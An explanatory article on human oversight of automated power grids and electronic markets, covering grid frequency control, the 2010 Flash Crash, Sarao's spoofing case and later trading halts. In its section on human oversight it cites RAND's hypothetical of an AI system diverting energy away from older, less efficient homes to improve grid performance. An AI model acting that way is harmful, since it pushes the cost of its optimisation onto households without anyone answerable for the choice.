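# Human oversight of automated power grids and financial trading

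## What people do when machines run a grid or a market

Human oversight of automated systems means that people can approve, watch, limit, stop or restart machines that otherwise act by themselves. Power grids and financial markets are two of the largest systems that depend on it. In both, devices and software take most actions without human approval, often faster than a person could notice, while people set the rules beforehand and step in when something goes wrong. AI systems have begun to advise people in both sectors and, in some places, to act on their own. Nobody could run either system by hand, so the value of being able to judge, stop or overrule the automation depends on what the machines do and how much time they leave people to respond.

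### How a grid stays in balance

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* (2004), the official inquiry into the North American blackout of 2003, gives two reasons why grids are hard to run. First, generators have to produce electricity at the moment customers use it, because nobody can store it cheaply in large quantities, though batteries have since eased this problem a little. Second, operators (the people in a control room who run part of a grid in real time) cannot steer alternating current like water through a valve. The current divides among all the lines open to it, so when one line goes out of service, its load moves at once to the others.

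Frequency shows whether supply matches demand. All the generators on a grid turn in step, at 60 cycles per second (60 hertz) in North America and 50 in Europe, and when demand exceeds supply they slow down. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021), a training reference from the body that sets North American reliability standards, describes what follows when a generator fails, which happens daily. First the spinning mass of the remaining machines gives up some of its energy, which slows the fall. Then governors, speed controllers that work much like cruise control in a car, add power. Each governor responds to the frequency at its own generator and needs no signal from a control room. Its response is proportional to the error:

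share of capacity added = (frequency drop ÷ normal frequency) ÷ droop

A generator's governor has a droop setting, typically 5%. With that setting, a drop of 0.1 hertz on a 60-hertz grid makes the governor raise the generator's output by about 3.3% of its capacity, if the generator has that much to spare. Governors stop the frequency from falling further but do not return it to 60 hertz.

That job belongs to automatic generation control, a central program that collects data every two to six seconds and tells selected power plants to produce more or less. It works from a figure called the area control error. Leaving out small corrections, the formula is:

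error = (actual net export − scheduled net export) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

B is a negative number, in megawatts per tenth of a hertz, that expresses how much the region must help its neighbours support the common frequency. In NERC's worked example, a region has bought 300 megawatts but is drawing 310, B is −50, and the frequency is 60.01 hertz. The error is −10 + 5 = −5 megawatts, so the region should generate 5 megawatts more, although an operator who looked only at the slightly high frequency would have reduced generation.

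A grid must also balance reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that does no net work but raises or lowers voltage. Reactive power travels poorly over heavily loaded lines, so it has to come from nearby. Automatic regulators on most generators adjust it. Too little reactive power can lead to a voltage collapse, and too much voltage can cause dangerous electric arcs.

NERC's *Reliability Fundamentals of System Protection* (2010) distinguishes control systems, which hold quantities such as voltage within limits, from protective relays, which detect faults and signal circuit breakers to disconnect the equipment. According to IEEE's reference page *Power Systems Protection*, this can take as little as one to three cycles, though the University of Utah's *Protection notes* give two cycles, a thirtieth of a second, as the fastest opening time for some large gas-filled breakers. Engineers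 set the relays so that the one nearest the fault acts first. But disconnecting one line to protect it can overload the next and start a cascade, a chain of failures in which each loss causes another. If frequency drops to a preset level, other relays start load shedding, which means cutting off some customers to keep the rest of the grid running.

Grid operators' main rule is to run the grid so that it could survive the loss of its most important single generator or line. After such a loss, the standards in force in 2003 gave them at most 30 minutes to make the grid safe against the next one. In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020), Marot, Rozier and colleagues describe the options at RTE, the French transmission company where they work. Operators can switch lines to reroute power, change some production, trim consumption by a few percent or use batteries. They mostly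 search for a solution by hand and check it in a simulator. Switching a line is quick, but starting a power plant can take hours. Operators also have some discretion over when to act. NERC notes that its standards give no specific guidance on when an operator should intervene to correct frequency.

### How an electronic market works

An electronic exchange keeps an order book, a list of offers to buy and offers to sell. Its computer fills the best-priced orders first and, among orders at the same price, the earliest. Market makers are firms that post offers both to buy and to sell and earn the spread, the gap between the two prices. They supply much of the market's liquidity, the volume that others can buy or sell at once without moving the price much. The legal scholars Rauterberg and Mahoney describe how automated matching mostly replaced deals made face to face or by telephone in US share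 trading, and firms running algorithms displaced the older specialists and dealers.

An execution algorithm splits a large order, such as a pension fund's, into small ones and sends them to the market by a fixed rule. A high-frequency trader is a firm whose programs trade within fractions of a second and hold positions only briefly. Staff at the US market regulator, the SEC (2014), distinguished between the two in a review of research on high-frequency trading. The distinction matters when explaining a crash, because an execution algorithm is filling a customer's order, while a high-frequency trader's programs trade for the firm's own profit.

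Speed matters because offers go out of date. If share-index futures jump in Chicago, offers to sell related shares elsewhere become too cheap, and fast firms race to buy before the owners cancel. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measures these races using nine weeks of London Stock Exchange messages from 2015. Earlier studies had only the successful orders, but these records also included failed attempts. The average large-company share had 537 races a day. Most often the winner beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). Races made up about 22% of trading volume in those shares, and six firms won 82% of the races. The researchers estimate that ending the races would cut investors' cost of liquidity by 17%, though they also credit electronic trading as a whole with making markets cheaper to use.

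The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) finds that algorithms have improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, but that some types may make periods of stress worse.

Staff on a firm's risk desk watch its orders, positions and losses. Software performs the checks that keep pace with trading, such as blocking any order above a maximum size before it leaves the firm. Staff may also have a kill switch, which immediately stops a trading system and cancels its open orders. *Equity trading in the 21st century* warned about poorly capitalised brokers that let electronic traders use the broker's name to access the market without sufficient real-time controls. Knight Capital, which commissioned the paper, lost control of its trading software in 2012.

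### How much time people have

People need time just to notice a problem. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012) cites about 650 milliseconds for a chess grandmaster to realise that she is in trouble, before she decides what to do. It reports 18,520 sudden price crashes and spikes in individual shares between 2006 and 2011, and treats the fastest, including crashes shorter than 650 milliseconds, as a sign that trading had entered an all-machine phase. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025), which extends the study of such events to 2014 and 2021, agrees that they leave staff very little opportunity to intervene but says that human traders may also set some of them off. The speed of a price move is therefore weak evidence of what caused it.

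| Time | What happens | Sector | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 microseconds | Most common winning margin in a trading race | Market | Aquilina and colleagues |
| 17–50 milliseconds | Relay and circuit breaker isolate a fault (one to three cycles at 60 hertz) | Grid | IEEE |
| Milliseconds to seconds | Governors change generators' output | Grid | NERC |
| Under 650 milliseconds | Fastest share-price crashes | Market | *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* |
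| Fractions of a second to seconds | Relays shed load automatically | Grid | NERC |
| 2–6 seconds | Automatic generation control receives new data | Grid | NERC |
| Seconds to many minutes | Risk manager notices a fault, finds its source and stops trading | Market | Rough estimate, not a measurement |
| 1–10 minutes | Automatic generation control and operators restore frequency | Grid | NERC |
| Up to 30 minutes | Operators prepare the grid for the next possible loss (2003 rule) | Grid | U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force |
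| 10 minutes to hours | Operators bring in and rebuild reserves | Grid | NERC |

### Forms of human oversight

The phrase "human control" covers several arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before the machine carries it out, as when a French operator tests a switching plan in the simulator and then orders it. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, as operators do with automatic generation control. People can also set limits in advance, such as the frequency at which relays cut off customers or the largest order a program may send. Finally, they can stop and restart the system.

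A trading firm can cancel its orders and stop trading, although it can still lose money on what it has already bought. Grid operators have no similar option, because shutting down a grid causes a blackout.

Machines act too fast for people to approve each action. During a short circuit on a transmission line, nearby generators cannot deliver their full power, so they speed up, and after a critical time they fall out of step with the rest of the grid. European rules set out by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, require faults that could destabilise the wider grid to be cleared within a time limit the grid operator has calculated beforehand. A relay and breaker that need 50 milliseconds take a thirteenth of the 650 milliseconds the chess grandmaster needed to notice a problem. In the market, NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, a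 summary of the London study, reports about 71,000 races a day across 350 shares, or more than two every second of the trading day. A winning margin of 10 microseconds is 1/65,000 of the grandmaster's time.

Both cases still depend on human judgement, but people exercised it in advance, when they calculated the clearing time and wrote the trading rule. They had time to think, but they had to imagine the situation they were planning for.

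### The case for human oversight

Four claims support keeping people in control, and real events can contradict each one. The most common is that people can handle situations the system wasn't designed for. Marot and colleagues describe operators' work as adaptable decision-making rather than following prepared scenarios. Good evidence would be a case in which operators improved matters by doing something no rule provided for. Following an emergency checklist is weaker evidence, because a program could follow it too.

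Some also say that people can break feedback between machines. A program that sells when prices fall pushes them lower, which can trigger another program's sale. Investigators looked for this pattern after the US market crash of 6 May 2010. Similarly, when a relay disconnects an overloaded line, power shifts to neighbouring lines and can overload them too. Each device may work as its designers intended and still cause harm in combination with the others. Someone who can see the whole system could interrupt the feedback if they notice it in time. In a market, a preset trading halt (an automatic pause after a large price move) can also interrupt it, without anyone making a decision at that moment.

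Load shedding also raises the question of who bears the harm, because it cuts off some people's power for the sake of others. RAND, the US research organisation, gives the example of an AI system that diverts energy away from older, less efficient homes because doing so improves the grid's performance. Fixed rules involve a similar but less visible choice, made when an engineer assigns one district and not another to the relays that cut power first. The argument for human oversight can therefore only be that someone must answer for the choice, whether a person or a machine carries it out. Marot and colleagues held in 2020 that only humans could reasonably provide such accountability. But operators who could face liability or retaliation have a reason to delay shedding load. The Task Force recommended protecting them from both when they shed load under approved guidelines.

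The fourth claim is that people can restore a failed system. After a blackout, operators start generators that need no outside power, known as black-start units, and coordinate rebuilding the grid from there. This looks like the strongest of the four claims, but machines still do part of the work, since NERC says that black-start units must be able to control frequency on their own.

### The case against it

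The most obvious objection to human oversight is that people are slow, as the table shows, but this matters only where harm arrives faster than a person can respond. Operators may have half an hour to respond when a grid has lost one line and is safe until it loses another, and a firm has time to switch off software that is losing money steadily.

People are also inattentive, or may become so when they rarely have to intervene. Marot and colleagues, who are experienced engineers, warn that persuasive recommendations could lead control-room staff to rely on the software and gradually lose their expertise, with potentially catastrophic results when it fails. They did not measure this effect, but it is tested more directly by experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, without adequate checking. Inattention is not always the person's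 fault. The same engineers describe operators in front of dozens of screens, with plenty of information and little indication of what to do about it.

Even attentive people make errors. They hold on to the first piece of information they see and notice what confirms it. New operators can fixate on one problem and miss another, while experts can be overconfident. The right response may also be counterintuitive, as in NERC's example of a region that should raise its output while the frequency is high. An intervention can therefore make things worse, so an example of people intervening doesn't necessarily show that they should be allowed to.

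The last objection is that supervisors can be blamed for accidents they had no real chance to prevent. Suppose a company gives someone the authority to stop a system that acts in 50 milliseconds. After an accident, the records will show that the supervisor had this authority and did not use it. The company can point to human oversight, and the supervisor takes the blame for a decision that designers and managers made long before.

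The remedy depends on the objection. That people react too slowly is a reason for them to set limits in advance, which is still human oversight. The objection about blame is a reason to give supervisors enough time and information to act, or else to stop calling them responsible.

### Fixed rules, machine learning and AI agents

Most of the automation behind past failures followed fixed rules. An engineer or programmer wrote down what the device should do under which conditions, so after a failure investigators can compare the rule with what happened. The rule may have been wrong, the software may have had a bug, or conditions may have arisen that the rule's author never considered.

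A machine-learning system derives its behaviour from examples, so there may be no written rule to read. According to RAND, this means people may be unable to find out why a system running a grid made a harmful decision or how to correct it, and the system may behave erratically in a natural disaster or another emergency that its training data hardly covered. An AI agent plans and carries out a sequence of actions towards a goal without anyone approving each step, so people have to judge a whole course of action, including steps that look harmless individually.

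A failure of fixed-rule software can still be relevant to other kinds of automation. If a trading program lost money for many minutes because staff could not tell which system was at fault, staff supervising an AI agent could face the same trouble. The time available, the quality of the alarms and the presence of a working kill switch matter for any kind of system. But such a failure is not evidence of how often a learning system will go wrong, or in what way. A long record of reliable relays is also no evidence that a neural network would do their job safely, and the same limit applies to drawing conclusions about relays from an AI agent's strange mistake.

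Some failures may also be unlike any in the older record. RAND researchers ran thousands of simulations of a working grid in which some operators had AI and others did not. As more operators had AI, the whole grid began to perform worse. Operators with AI chose from a much wider range of actions, and those without it struggled to understand these actions and to respond as conditions fluctuated. A simulation cannot establish that a real grid would behave this way, but the simulated problem arose from interactions between control rooms, so testing any single AI system would not have found it.

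## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share and futures prices fell by 5–6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Regulators traced the fall to a large sale by a program that followed fixed rules and took no account of price. Staff at the selling company had chosen the program. A fixed rule, written by other people, later paused the futures market for five seconds. In the share market, firms' systems stopped so that staff could find out what was happening, and some prices then fell almost to zero.

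Staff of the SEC and of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, took nearly five months to reconstruct the afternoon in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Their *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), published twelve days after the crash, noted that trading data were neither standardised nor fully automated. Nobody watching on the day could have understood events as fully as the investigators later did.

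### A sale with no price limit

Worries about European debt had been pushing prices down all day, and the main US indices had already lost more than 4%. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. The company was hedging its large portfolio of shares, since selling the futures would make money if share prices fell. The regulators did not name the company, but a news story reposted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010) identified it as the fund manager Waddell & Reed.

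According to the CFTC and SEC, a customer with an order of this size could choose how much human judgement to involve. The customer could give the order to an intermediary, enter it manually or use an execution algorithm, which can take account of price, time and volume. The company chose an algorithm that aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. It sold all 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes.

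The same company had made a sale of this size within the previous year. For that earlier sale, it combined manual trading with several algorithms that responded to price and time as well as volume, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. The sale on 6 May was at least 15 times as fast.

This comparison is the strongest evidence for keeping people involved in trading, but it doesn't isolate their contribution. The earlier sale also used algorithms that took account of price, and these might have slowed down by themselves in a falling market. The market on 6 May was also under unusual strain. The comparison does show that the company knew a slower way to sell. On 6 May its staff oversaw the sale mainly by setting limits in advance, and they left out the most important one.

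### How rising volume speeds up the seller

Selling 9% of volume sounds cautious. In a quiet market the program sells slowly, and in a busy one, where there are normally more buyers, it sells faster. The trouble is that volume counts every trade, including those in which intermediaries pass the same contracts among themselves. The program's rule was roughly:

sales this minute = 0.09 × volume in the previous minute

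In a made-up example, other traders exchange 20,000 contracts a minute whatever the program does, and the program starts by selling 9% of that, or 1,800. If each of these 1,800 contracts changes hands six times within the minute, they add 10,800 to the volume, bringing it to 30,800. The program then sells 9% of that, or 2,772. The table shows the program's sales in each minute under three assumptions about how often its contracts change hands.

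| Minute | Once | 6 times | 15 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| 2 | 1,962 | 2,772 | 4,230 |
| 3 | 1,977 | 3,297 | 7,511 |
| 4 | 1,978 | 3,580 | 11,939 |

If the contracts change hands only once, sales settle just below 2,000 a minute. If they change hands six times, sales settle at about 3,900 a minute. Above roughly 11 times (1 ÷ 0.09), sales keep growing until the order is complete or trading stops, because each minute's sales create enough volume to trigger larger sales in the next.

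The real market was more complicated, since other people were selling too and frightened traders trade more anyway. But the program did speed up. It sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, or some 2,600 a minute, and the other 40,000 in the next six or seven minutes, or about 6,000 a minute. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) used records that identify the account behind every trade, and found that volume per minute during the 36 minutes of fall and recovery was nearly eight times what it had been earlier in the day. At that earlier volume, the same 9% rule would have spread the sale over well over an hour.

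### The fall

At first, high-frequency traders, investors who meant to keep the contracts, and arbitrageurs bought what the program was selling. The arbitrageurs bought the cheap futures and immediately sold the matching shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. Their sales spread the selling pressure from the futures market in Chicago to the share market.

By 2:41 high-frequency traders had bought about 3,300 more contracts than they had sold. They hold positions only briefly, so they began to sell, and over the next three minutes they reduced their holdings by about 2,000 contracts while the program was still selling. The combined selling pushed the futures down by about 3%, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press summary of the joint report. Arbitrageurs drove SPY down by as much.

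Then the high-frequency traders began trading mostly with one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The regulators compared this to a game of hot potato. The selling program could not distinguish this trading from real demand. Under its rule, it had to respond to 27,000 contracts of volume by selling about 2,400 more in the following minute.

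By 2:45:28, buy orders in the order book had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. At its average pace up to then, the program alone could have sold that many in about 25 seconds. The regulators concluded that high volume is not a reliable sign of liquidity, although the 9% rule used it as one.

### The five-second futures pause

At 2:45:28 the exchange's computer halted trading in the E-Mini for five seconds under a rule called Stop Logic, without anyone making the decision at the time. The rule checks whether a chain of pending orders would move the price too far too fast. Many of these are stop-loss orders, which customers place in advance to sell if the price falls to a chosen level, so one sale can trigger the next. For the E-Mini, the rule allowed a move of 6 index points, a little over half a percent at that day's prices.

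Kirilenko and colleagues explain that during the pause, traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but the computer did not execute any. After five seconds, it reopened the market with the same auction procedure it used at the start of each day, setting a single starting price from all the waiting orders. A trader who wanted to buy no longer had to worry that the price would drop again immediately after the purchase.

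Prices stabilised when trading resumed at 2:45:33 and soon began to rise. The E-Mini had lost 5.1% since 2:32, and it gained 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. The exchange's owner says the pause gave traders the chance to bring buy orders back. This is plausible, although we can't rule out from a single case that buyers would have returned anyway once prices were low enough. The explanation is supported by the fact that the big seller's program sold even faster after the pause, yet prices rose, so the recovery must have come from new buying.

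During the five-second pause, traders could notice that the market had stopped, and a few may have entered an order, but they could hardly investigate why. Programs probably supplied much of the new buying. If the pause worked, it is evidence for limits that people set in advance, but it provides little evidence about live human judgement.

### The second stage: individual shares

The pause applied only to futures. Individual shares kept trading on many separate exchanges and other venues, where the worst of the crash came later.

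Many firms that normally bought and sold shares all day had programmed their systems to stop if prices moved beyond a set threshold, so that traders and risk managers could assess the situation before resuming. As prices plunged, many of these systems stopped at about the same time. The firms' withdrawals were correlated because they were reacting to the same price falls under similar rules, and they did not need to copy one another.

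According to the regulators' interviews, staff then tried to establish whether the prices were real or came from faulty data, how much their firm had lost, how close it was to its risk limits and whether exchanges would later cancel the day's trades. Some feared there had been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Bad data made these questions harder to answer. James Angel argued in testimony to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that poor market data had made the crash worse, because firms that usually buy when prices dip can't trade without prices they trust.

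After this check, some firms went on trading, some offered worse prices or smaller amounts, and a significant number withdrew altogether. Others switched to trading by hand, but with volume up nearly tenfold, they could follow only some of their usual shares. People who take over a whole market from an automated system at the moment of greatest stress can't do all of its work.

With so many buyers gone, sell orders were matched with stub quotes. These were offers to buy at a cent or sell at $100,000, which market makers posted only to meet an obligation to quote prices and didn't expect anyone to accept. Many of the sellers were ordinary customers whose stop-loss orders had turned into orders to sell at any price. Preliminary figures from the SEC (2010) include 11,510 trades at prices down 90% or more, in which 3.55 million shares sold for $557,516, or about 16 cents each. A few trades took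 place at extremely high prices instead, and Angel noted one in Sotheby's, the auction house, at $100,000 a share.

Over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. sold within 10% of their 2:40 price. But in those 20 minutes, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 stocks and funds took place at least 60% away from the 2:40 price.

### Whether human caution helped or harmed

Stopping to check was sensible for a single firm. If it had bought a share at a tenth of its usual price and sold futures to protect itself, and the exchange then cancelled the purchase, it would have been left with only the futures position, which would have lost money as the market recovered. Without checking, a firm could also have kept buying because of a faulty data feed.

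The firms' caution harmed the market as a whole, at least for some minutes. Each firm that stopped trading left fewer buyers for the remaining sellers, many of whom were private customers who did not know that the professional traders had left. The people who paused the systems were protecting their own firms and had no duty to protect those customers.

In the Chicago futures market, nobody could buy or sell for five seconds, and then everyone returned together through an auction. In the share market, by contrast, buyers stopped one by one while exchanges continued to execute sell orders. The buyers' pauses to think did less damage than the trading that continued during them. For this reason, Kirilenko and colleagues recommended more use of short pauses with a coordinated reopening in a 2014 revision of their study. Two weeks after the crash, SEC chair Mary Schapiro told a Senate committee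 that regulators and exchanges were working on pauses for individual shares (Schapiro, 2010).

Human judgement also played a part in the recovery. As staff confirmed that their data and systems were sound, they resumed trading, and by 3:08 most prices were close to normal. It's hard to say what would have happened if the systems had not paused. They might have bought the cheap shares and ended the fall sooner, or they might have sold, as high-frequency traders had done in the futures market a few minutes before.

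### The cancelled trades

After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, agreed to cancel every trade made at least 60% away from the share's price at 2:40, more than 20,000 trades in total.

The cancellations rescued customers who had sold for pennies, but the 60% threshold was arbitrary. Someone who sold a $50 share for $19, a fall of 62%, got it back, while someone who sold it for $21, a fall of 58%, did not. Buyers who had stepped in at very low prices, as the market needed, lost their purchases. The exchanges also chose the threshold after the event, so a firm deciding at 2:47 whether to buy could not have known which trades would stand. If officials can correct a machine's mistakes afterwards, people may be more reluctant to act while the mistakes are happening, unless everyone knows the rules beforehand.

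### The futures exchange's objection

CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, responded to the joint report the day after its release. It defended the seller and denied that the futures market had malfunctioned. As the operator of that market it had an obvious interest in the answer, but its figures deserve attention:

- The 75,000 contracts made up 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume of 5.7 million, and less than 9% of the volume while the company was selling.
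- In the three and a half minutes of steepest decline, the company accounted for less than 5% of sales.
- The company sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising.

This is consistent with the regulators' numbers. If the program had sold 35,000 contracts by the time prices hit their low, it sold the other 40,000, just over half, as prices recovered. The figure of less than 5% also fits the program's rule. It sold 9% of the previous minute's volume, so if volume doubled from one minute to the next, its share of current trading would drop to about 4.5%.

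The disagreement is about how to interpret the figures. CME compared the sale with total volume, but the amount that intermediaries were prepared to hold is a better comparison, because much of the volume was the same contracts passing back and forth. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the combined net holdings of all the accounts they classed as intermediaries never exceeded 6,000 contracts on 6 May or the three days before. Other buyers had to take at least 69,000 of the 75,000, and they would buy only if the price was low enough. The sale was very large by this measure, and it was also the largest one-day change in any trader's E-Mini position since the beginning of the year.

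CME's figures make it less likely that someone at the fund company could have prevented the crash by using a kill switch once prices plunged. Stopping the program in the last minutes would have directly removed less than 5% of the sales. Stopping it at 2:35 or 2:40 would probably have helped more, but the fall didn't yet look like a crash. The company's staff had their best chance when they chose the program's settings, before 2:32.

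### The role of high-frequency traders

Much of the public blamed high-frequency traders. In a June 2010 survey, over 80% of US retail financial advisers named overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading as the main cause of the day's volatility. The study by Kirilenko and colleagues is the most detailed test of this belief. The regulators used an early version of it in their own account, so neither independently confirms the other.

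The researchers analysed every E-Mini trade from 3 to 6 May. Using only the first three days, they identified accounts that traded back and forth without building up large positions. They classified the most active of these accounts as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. They kept every account in the same group on 6 May, even if it behaved differently that day. They then compared each group's trades with price changes second by second.

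Market makers tended to buy as prices fell, which slows a fall, while high-frequency traders tended to buy in the same second as prices rose and to sell as they fell. On the three ordinary days, prices rose in the second after high-frequency traders were net buyers and stayed higher for the following 20 seconds. One reason is that these traders are quick to take the last contracts available at the best price. If 100 offers to buy remain at one price and a fall is coming, a fast firm sells to those buyers first, and slower sellers have to accept the next price down. This brings a price change forward by a few milliseconds on a calm day, but it can deepen the fall in a market that is running out of buyers.

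On 6 May high-frequency traders followed the same pattern as on the days before, while market makers changed theirs. Kirilenko and colleagues wrote in an early draft that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made the volatility worse, and they kept that view in the 2014 version. The version published in 2017 instead emphasises that the traders' behaviour did not change. These findings are compatible, since a program that behaves as usual can cause harm when conditions around it change.

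The study covers only four days and one contract, so it can't show what the same firms were doing in shares. The researchers also wanted to find out how much high-frequency trading costs market makers and whether it drives them away, but they couldn't because the CFTC had closed academic access to the data.

### Fragmented markets

Another explanation concerns how trading in nearly identical products is split across markets. A seller of E-Minis normally reaches buyers in the share market too, because arbitrageurs buy E-Minis and sell the equivalent shares. In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Menkveld and Yueshen examined the large seller's trades and argued that this link between the E-Mini and SPY may have broken down during the crash and recovery. If so, the seller lost access to much of the market's usual liquidity, and the E-Mini price had to fall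 further to attract buyers in Chicago.

Nanex, a company that sells market data, claimed that the seller's program only posted offers to sell and waited for buyers to accept them, in which case it could hardly have been forcing the price down. Menkveld and Yueshen found that about half of the program's orders were of this kind and the rest sold immediately at the best price available, so the program was more aggressive than Nanex claimed, though less so than early accounts suggested.

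Other evidence links fragmentation to the second stage. Madhavan (2012) found that trading in the exchange-traded funds whose prices fell to stub quotes was spread over relatively many venues. This helps explain why only some funds traded at absurd prices, but not what started the fall. Neither study rules out the large sale as a cause. They add a reason why a market that had coped with a similar sale before failed to cope with this one. This fits the view of Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, who wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit".

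### The case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, the US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in west London, with spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to create a false impression of supply or demand. According to the CFTC, on 6 May he used a program that kept large sell orders a few steps above the current price and moved them as the price moved, so that they were unlikely to trade. The CFTC alleged that these orders were worth about $170–200 million and at times made up 20–29% of all sell orders in the E-Mini order book.

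Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home detention. His plea established that he manipulated the market, but not that he caused the crash. Even the CFTC's head of enforcement said only that Sarao had contributed to an order imbalance that was one of the conditions for the crash.

There are good reasons for this caution. Sarao used similar methods on many other days when no crash followed, and on 6 May he switched the program off at about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall. His orders amounted to at most about 3,700 contracts, at about $55,000 each, while the fund company actually sold 75,000. Still, other traders' programs could detect his orders and may have bought less in response, so he may well have further reduced buying in a market that was already thin.

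## Trading halts after 2010

US exchanges adopted the first market-wide trading halts in 1988, the year after the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell 22.6% in a day. The halts start automatically, but according to IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers (Part 1)* (2020), their stated aim was to improve the flow of information in an extreme market and give people more opportunity to assess that information.

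The market's fall on 6 May 2010 did not trigger these halts, because the Dow fell by about 9% and the lowest threshold was 10%. Even a 10% fall would not have triggered one, because that threshold stopped applying at 2:30 p.m., two minutes before the fund company began its sale. Craig Donohue, then head of CME Group, told regulators in his *Statement of Craig S. Donohue* (2010) that the threshold at that hour was 20%.

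The New York Stock Exchange had a rule for slowing trading in a single stock, but other exchanges did not have to follow it. The exchange slowed trading in Accenture, a consulting company, at 2:46:10. Donohue believed that orders then went to exchanges with fewer buyers. Accenture shares sold for one cent at 2:47:54.

### Price bands for single shares

In June 2010 exchanges began to pause any S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. All of them had to stop together, but it took a trade at a bad price to start the pause. The Limit Up-Limit Down plan, which the SEC approved on a trial basis in 2012 and permanently in 2019, prevents trades at such prices. The LULD Plan sets a band around each share's recent price:

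price band = reference price ± (reference price × percentage)

The reference price is the average over the previous five minutes of trading. For shares above $3, the percentage is 5% for large companies and 10% for most others, and the large companies' bands double in the last 25 minutes of the day.

If a large company's share has a reference price of $25, nobody can buy or sell it below $23.75 or above $26.25. If the lowest offer to sell drops to $23.75, trading continues without a pause only if buyers take, or sellers cancel, all the offers at that price within 15 seconds. Otherwise the exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute pause, which it may extend by another five. The share then reopens with an auction at that exchange, as Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ* explains.

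Software does nearly all of this, but the plan leaves one decision to the listing exchange. If buyers bid only below the band while sellers hold out for more, trading stalls without starting the countdown to an automatic pause. The exchange may then declare a pause if trading looks abnormal. The bands don't limit how far a share can fall in a day, because the reference price follows recent trades downwards.

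### The market-wide halt

Under the current market-wide rules, trading in all US shares and share options stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close, and again if it falls 13% below that close. Each of these halts can happen only once a day, and neither applies from 3:25 p.m. onwards. A fall of 20% from the previous close ends trading for the day at any hour.

Exchanges first used these rules on Monday 9 March 2020, as fear of COVID-19 spread and oil prices collapsed. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) gives the official timeline. S&P 500 futures had fallen overnight to their 5% limit, so a halt in shares looked likely. Staff at the New York Stock Exchange opened a conference call with other exchanges and regulators before the halt began.

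Share trading began at 9:30. Software that checked the index every second registered a 7% fall at 9:34:13 and sent a warning message. The exchanges' systems then halted more than 9,000 shares and funds. The Chicago futures exchange did not receive these messages, so its staff listened to the call and stopped trading by hand about a minute later. About 4,400 futures and options contracts were traded that month in the gaps between share halts and futures halts.

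During a halt, traders can generally cancel orders and enter new ones for the reopening. The auctions began at 9:49:13. The index climbed to 5.5% below Friday's close, then fell again and finished the day down 7.6%.

During the halt, traders decided whether to buy, sell or stay out, though their programs could also make many of those choices. Exchange staff kept one another informed and ran the reopening, which depended on a few firms. The five most active firms generally accounted for a larger share of trading in the reopening auctions than in ordinary opening auctions.

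People also do much of their work before a halt happens. The exchanges rehearse market-wide halts four times a year. Preparations for a 2019 test showed that they had different plans for reopening on the morning after a 20% fall, and they agreed on a common procedure in March 2020.

### August 2015: halts that obscured prices

Donohue had warned in 2010 that pauses in single shares could disrupt trading in funds and futures based on an index. A fund that holds 500 shares is hard to price when some of them aren't trading.

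Futures were at their 5% limit before the market opened on Monday 24 August 2015, according to the SEC staff research note *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). SPY, the large S&P 500 fund, opened down 5.2%, was down 7.8% by 9:35 and had risen above its opening price by 9:40. The SEC counted 1,278 trading halts that day, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded funds and similar products, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*.

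Human judgement contributed to the trouble. The New York Stock Exchange opens shares partly by hand on volatile days. By 9:35 it had opened only 38% of the S&P 500 companies it listed, according to the summary of the SEC note in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. Other exchanges were already trading the unopened shares, but the official index used only the listing exchange's prices, so it used Friday's close for those shares.

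The index therefore fell by no more than 5.2%, while the shares in SPY were down 8% at live prices. An index based on live prices would probably have triggered the market-wide halt. Instead, trading in hundreds of funds stopped and restarted separately. The company that calculates the index later switched to prices from all exchanges.

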